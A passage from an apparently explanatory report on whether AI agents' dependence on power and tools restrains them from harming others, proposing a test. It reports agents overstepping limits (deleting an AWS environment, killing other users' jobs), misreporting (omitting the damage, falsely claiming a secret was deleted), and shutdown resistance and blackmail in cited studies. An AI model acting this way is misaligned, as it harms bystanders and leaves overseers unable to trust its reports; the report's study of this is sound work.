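That is true only if the AI is very patient. If it gave each exchange 0.1 per cent less weight than the one before, trading forever would be worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. At 0.05 per cent, trading forever would be worth 6,000, and the AI would keep the peace. A small chance after each exchange that the trade would end for some other reason would have the same effect as impatience. The proposal therefore works better if people and AI systems trade often and expect to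 go on doing so.

Even when trade is very profitable, fear can still lead to an attack. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better to attack first, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade would be worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of people attacking is below one half. If trade would be worth 10,000, that limit rises to five in six. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving each side reason to expect peace from the other.

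People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last even if AI became better than people at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. The accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning that she gives up less than the lawyer would by doing them.

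This shows that trade could continue, but not that people could earn a living from it. If the lawyer could rent a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the tax return would cost her only $50, and the accountant would have to charge less than that. Developers can copy AI systems wherever they have enough computing power, so AI labour could become very cheap.

The main weakness for bystanders is that the game treats humanity as a single player. An AI that had profitable contracts with a company but no dealings with the town next to the data centre could black out the town and keep all its contracts. But Salib and Goldstein also argue that an AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. The town might then be able to sue the AI for the blackout. This would protect residents who had nothing to sell, if they could prove what the AI had done and collect damages.

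The same property rights would let an AI buy generators, robots and other substitutes for the people it traded with. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems are less likely than it may seem to use their rights to become more powerful and more dangerous, and they expect any effect of the rights to be good on balance. That outcome depends on trade remaining profitable for longer than it takes the AI to become independent.

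### Institutions that serve people because they need them

People may lose the protection of being needed even if no AI plans to break a deal with them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell.

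States need people to pay taxes, fight in wars, and mostly obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. This dependence gives people ways to resist bad treatment, such as going on strike, refusing to shoot at protesters, or overthrowing the government.

A state's need for people can protect far more of them than an AI's need for a few technicians would. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army cannot know which children will become engineers or officers, so it has a reason to educate all of them, including many whose work it will never need. An AI that knew which engineers it relied on could be much more selective about whom it protected.

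Oil-rich states show what can happen when a government needs its people less. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from abroad, such as oil sales, rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a government can pay less attention to the public and use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. This outcome isn't inevitable, as Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one.

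AI could reduce the need for people much further. A government might get most of its revenue by taxing AI companies and use machines as police and soldiers. These machines would not refuse orders out of sympathy for the crowd. Companies and states that kept people in these jobs might lose out to rivals that did not. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

High wages would not show that people are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before machines can do every task. People might remain well off for a time through investments or government payments while losing influence over how the economy develops. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses would stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

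The town could lose its electricity in this way without a blackout or a hostile agent. At first, the grid operator asked the data centre to use less power in the evenings so that households had enough. If nearly all of the operator's income later came from data centres, the operator would have little commercial reason to make that request or to repair the lines into the town.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government taxed AI companies and shared the money with everyone, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their work or taxes. The problem of keeping the economy responsive to people would become one of keeping the state responsive to them.

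Institutions also look after people for reasons other than needing them. Many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because others care about them. Kulveit and colleagues count voting among the ways people control institutions, but expect its influence to weaken as people lose their economic importance. It is hard to know how quickly that would happen, because no society has ever been able to do without human labour.

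They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. For the town, an assessor could also track how much of the grid operator's income comes from households, and check whether the law requires the operator to supply them even at a loss.

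## Checking whether real agents act on what they need

An agent's need for the grid protects people only if the agent acts on that need, and agents sometimes wreck things they are using. An assessor should ask why each such case happened, because different causes call for different remedies.

| Explanation | How it would look in the data centre | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent did not know | It thinks the data centre has its own power supply | Telling it which substation it uses |
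| It knew but did not weigh the loss | It notes that the substation feeds the data centre, then overloads it anyway | Better planning, since it already has the facts |
| It lost nothing by the damage | Its job finishes tonight | A reason that does not come from its needs, such as a penalty |

An agent that loses nothing from the damage it causes has made no mistake in pursuing its goal, so knowing more or planning better would not make it safer for the town. Incident reports rarely show which explanation is right, because they usually record what the agent did and sometimes what it wrote, but not what it would have done if it had depended more on what it damaged.

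### Agents that shut themselves down by accident

In the clearest cases, the agents did not know they were damaging something they needed. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, describes an agent that found duplicate Python programs running on its machine and tried to end them all. Its command killed every Python program on the system, including the agent itself. The agent was trying to start afresh, which it could not do once it had shut itself down, so it almost certainly did not realise the command would end it too.

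*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes a system for running large numbers of agents, reports two similar accidents. One agent searched every file on its machine and read a system file that triggered a bug, crashing the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine but ran the attack commands in its own workspace and crashed its own kernel. Both agents may have known that they needed a working kernel, but they failed to foresee that their actions would damage it. Crashes like these can also stop other people's tasks on the same infrastructure.

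An agent can also lose its credentials. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an agent that tried to open a text file on a researcher's website and got a simulated "not found" error. While responding to the error, it found a file of test questions from an AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI then blocked the account the agent was running on. Like the planners who cut power to the Texas gas fields, the agent probably had no information about the link, in this case that encountering such a file could get its account blocked.

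All these agents depended completely and immediately on what they lost, and that dependence did not restrain them. But the cases are anecdotes, and *ResearchGym* observed only one agent that shut itself down.

### The agent that wiped its own mail program

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report a more ambiguous case in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and software tools. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command, and talked to people mainly through Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

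One of the researchers gave an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept asking, and it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, Ash asked her to confirm, and when she did, it carried out the reset.

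Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had affected only Ash's machine, so Ash's owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to ignorance. They write that the agent "lacks an understanding of structural dependencies" and did not realise that its owner would also lose use of the mail program. Ash's false report supports part of this explanation, since Ash apparently did not understand where the email was stored.

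Ash may have known that it would lose its own access. It called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests that it recognised the consequences were serious. It may have failed to weigh them, or given more weight to the researcher's request. It may also have lost little, because people gave it most of its instructions on Discord and its owner could restore the mail program. The record doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

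Another episode with Ash is better evidence of an agent that knew about a drawback but did not act on it. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file for changes. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the programs later as problems. It then left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. The two programs used very little of its machine's resources, though, so the drawbacks may have been too small to matter.

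Shapira and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. The mail case therefore disproves the claim that an agent will never destroy a tool it uses. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures and one of them kept pushing until Ash gave in. The researchers also left out security measures that OpenClaw recommends, such as keeping strangers from messaging an agent. The case also cannot show whether Ash's need for email made any difference, since nobody had the same conversation with an agent that needed email more or not at all.

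### The Amazon outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four unnamed people. They said engineers had let Amazon's agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineers, and the usual requirement for a second person's approval did not apply.

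Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said that it had received no customer inquiries about the outage and had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

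The two accounts are mostly compatible. Excessive permissions would explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, and Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions.

Kiro almost certainly did not need Cost Explorer to keep working. A coding agent needs computers, storage and a language model, and Amazon says its computing, storage and AI services were unaffected. Kiro may have needed the environment for its task, but it planned to build a new one. If it expected the replacement to be ready within minutes, it expected to lose almost nothing, however long customers had to wait.

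The best explanation is therefore that Kiro lost nothing from the damage, though it may also have misjudged how long rebuilding would take. No public record shows what it expected. The outage is weak evidence about whether dependence restrains agents, because Kiro hardly depended on what it damaged. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026 also had no obvious need for the site after the evaluation ended.

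### Agents that push other people's jobs aside

Larger experiments can show how often agents do this kind of damage. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 situations in which an agent needs something that another job is already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. The agent has enough privileges to stop the other job. For each situation, the team first checked that the agent's task would succeed if the resource were free and that the other job was blocking it.

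In 44.5 per cent of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its task but the other job failed. The rate varied from 25 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in the same coding tool. In one run, GPT-5.5 needed a graphics processor to train a model, so it shut down a live AI service that was using it and reported only that the training was running.

An AI judge that read the records found that agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs. In 68.5 per cent of those runs, or about 44 per cent of all runs, they deliberately interfered anyway. When agents did not explicitly recognise the conflict, they interfered in 36.1 per cent of runs. An agent that runs into an obstacle is more likely both to mention it and to remove it, so this difference doesn't mean that noticing a conflict makes agents more aggressive.

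The agents lost nothing when the other job failed, because they needed the resource and not the job. An agent that needs disk space has a reason to keep the disk working, but it also has a reason to delete somebody else's download, just as an agent that needs power may cut off the town. Xie and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical case in which the agent would need the other job later, so their results cannot show whether that need would have restrained it.

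Asking the agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points. In about a third of the successful takeovers the team audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. An assessor therefore cannot rely on agents to report the damage they cause.

Two other recent benchmarks measure similar harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 tasks to count the changes an agent makes that its user did not authorise. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents do damage while completing harmless tasks. An assessor can use these benchmarks to measure how common collateral damage is, but testing whether dependence prevents it requires an experiment that changes only what the agent needs.

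### A test for restraint from dependence

An assessor could build such an experiment from the data-centre example. The agent gets a simulated job and control of the machines. Files on the system describe the same evening overload, which would produce a batch of results early but risk a 20-day blackout. The town's expected loss is the same in every version.

The versions differ only in whether the agent has 50 days of work left or one, and whether a second region, on a separate grid, could take over all its work. The table shows the loss the agent would expect from the step under the decision rule. The gain is 300 in every case.

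| | No second region | Second region available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 days of work left | 400, so it holds back | 0, so it goes ahead |
| One day of work left | 20, so it goes ahead | 0, so it goes ahead |

An agent that acted only on its needs would hold back in just one of the four versions. One that cared about the town might hold back in all of them. One that did not know about its dependence, or did not take it into account, would behave the same way in all four.

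To find out whether the agent didn't know it needed the grid or knew but didn't weigh the loss, the assessor can repeat the test and tell the agent plainly that a blackout would stop its job. If the agent now holds back when it needs the grid, it probably hadn't known. If its behaviour doesn't change, but it can correctly explain afterwards what a blackout would do to its job, it probably didn't weigh the loss. The assessor has to ask for this explanation after the test, because asking earlier might prompt the agent to be careful.

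The assessor also has to check that the agent received the information. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrects an earlier version that wrongly described the players as knowing the maximum length of their games.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the assessor does 200 runs of each version. With 50 days of work left and no second region, the agent takes the harmful step in 10 per cent of runs. With one day left, it does so in 30 per cent. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

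1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.076

or about 8 points. The true difference is therefore probably between 12 and 28 points. With only 20 runs of each version, the margin would be about 24 points, and the whole difference could be due to chance. Even 200 runs would not be enough to establish a difference between 10 and 15 per cent.

As a further check, the second region should make the agent more willing to go ahead when it has 50 days of work left, but make hardly any difference when it has one day left. If the rate were 10 per cent in the top left of the table and 30 per cent everywhere else, the second region would add 20 points in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. With 200 runs of each version, the margin of error on the gap between these two effects is about 12 points, which is still small enough to detect a 20-point gap.

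The formula assumes independent runs. Running one substation story 200 times would show how the agent behaves in that story, but perhaps not how it treats a shared database or bank account. The assessor should write many scenarios, each in all four versions. If the effect differs a lot between scenarios, the real margin is wider than 8 points.

Even a clear result might not reassure the town much. In this example, the agent holds back in 70 per cent of runs when it barely needs the grid, so something other than dependence explains most of its restraint. It still takes the step in one run out of ten when it needs the grid most.

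### Other reasons an agent might hold back

Language models learn from human writing and from their developers' training that they should not hurt people. An agent that has learned this may spare the town whether or not it needs the grid. If it almost never causes harm in any version of the test, the test cannot show whether its needs would have restrained it. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures this learned restraint directly, by testing whether agents in a simulated game will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that do not count towards their score.

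Learned habits can also look like responses to need. People usually contribute less to a common fund as a game goes on, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of 11 models, while seven contributed more at the end than at the start. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), where groups had to reach a shared target, one model skipped its last contribution 93 per cent of the time, whether or not the group still needed it. Such an agent might behave worse on the last day of its job simply because it follows a rule about last rounds. The second region helps detect this because it removes the need without moving the last day.

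Expected penalties are harder to separate from dependence. An agent with 50 days of work left would lose more by being switched off than one with a single day left, so it might be careful with the grid only to avoid punishment. The second region helps here too, because it would save the agent's work in a blackout but not if the company switched the agent off. If the agent with 50 days left is just as careful when it has the second region, penalties or manners probably explain its restraint better than its need for the grid does.

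*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) distinguishes penalties from two other reasons to follow a rule: social norms and the legitimacy of whoever made the rule. The grid operator's request should therefore have the same wording and source in every version of the test.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. It would then know that there is no town to harm and no grid that its work depends on, but it might still behave well because it expects someone to read the results. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that, in an Anthropic experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning.

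Test recognition may hide an effect of need if it is equally common in all four versions, or create a false effect if a conveniently placed second region makes some versions look artificial. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found only 11 clear signs of test recognition in 1,680 runs of realistic office tasks, but they note that searching the transcripts cannot reveal suspicions that a model never expresses.

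### The closest experiments so far

No published experiment appears to vary both how much an agent will later need a resource and the substitutes available for it, while holding the harm to others fixed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closest in method. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team's budget. They used eight versions of each task, changing one or two conditions at a time.

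Two of the versions allowed the models to use the shortcut. They used it in about 8 per cent of runs in the version where it helped them and in less than 1 per cent in the other. When the shortcut was forbidden, blocking the official procedure raised use of the shortcut from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Telling the models the task was critical made no difference.

This is good evidence that some models respond to what an action would gain them, which is *G* in the decision rule. For dependence to restrain them, models must also respond to what they would lose, which the experiment did not vary. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases of the behaviour, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none, so an assessor should test the model that the agent uses.

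In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied whether agents needed more power to survive. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, and each turn used up one unit of power. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid that, according to their instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. In two of the three versions, they started with enough power to survive without using the battery or the grid.

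Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini 1.5 model almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce, while some other models tapped it even when they had plenty. Scarcity substantially increased the harm done by nearly half of the 11 models. But the experiment gave agents that needed power a reason to cause harm, because tapping the grid took power from hospitals without endangering the agent's own supply. A test of restraint would need a version in which tapping too much could black out the agent as well. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

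*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* comes closer to varying how long an agent has something to lose. Its games had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini cooperated less when games were expected to be shorter, while OpenAI's model did not. However, the players had a reason to cooperate because their partner might retaliate, not because they shared a resource that could break.

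Chin also describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models resisted being switched off more often when they were told they would never run again. This suggests that a larger loss can change what a model does. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced much of the resistance in such tests to ambiguous instructions. Telling a model it will never run again may also evoke the many stories about machines that resist being shut down.

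An assessor could probably get a first result with little work by adapting GovSim, the simulated fishery. In the adapted version, a village would also rely on the lake, and only some groups of agents would know they will move to another lake next month.
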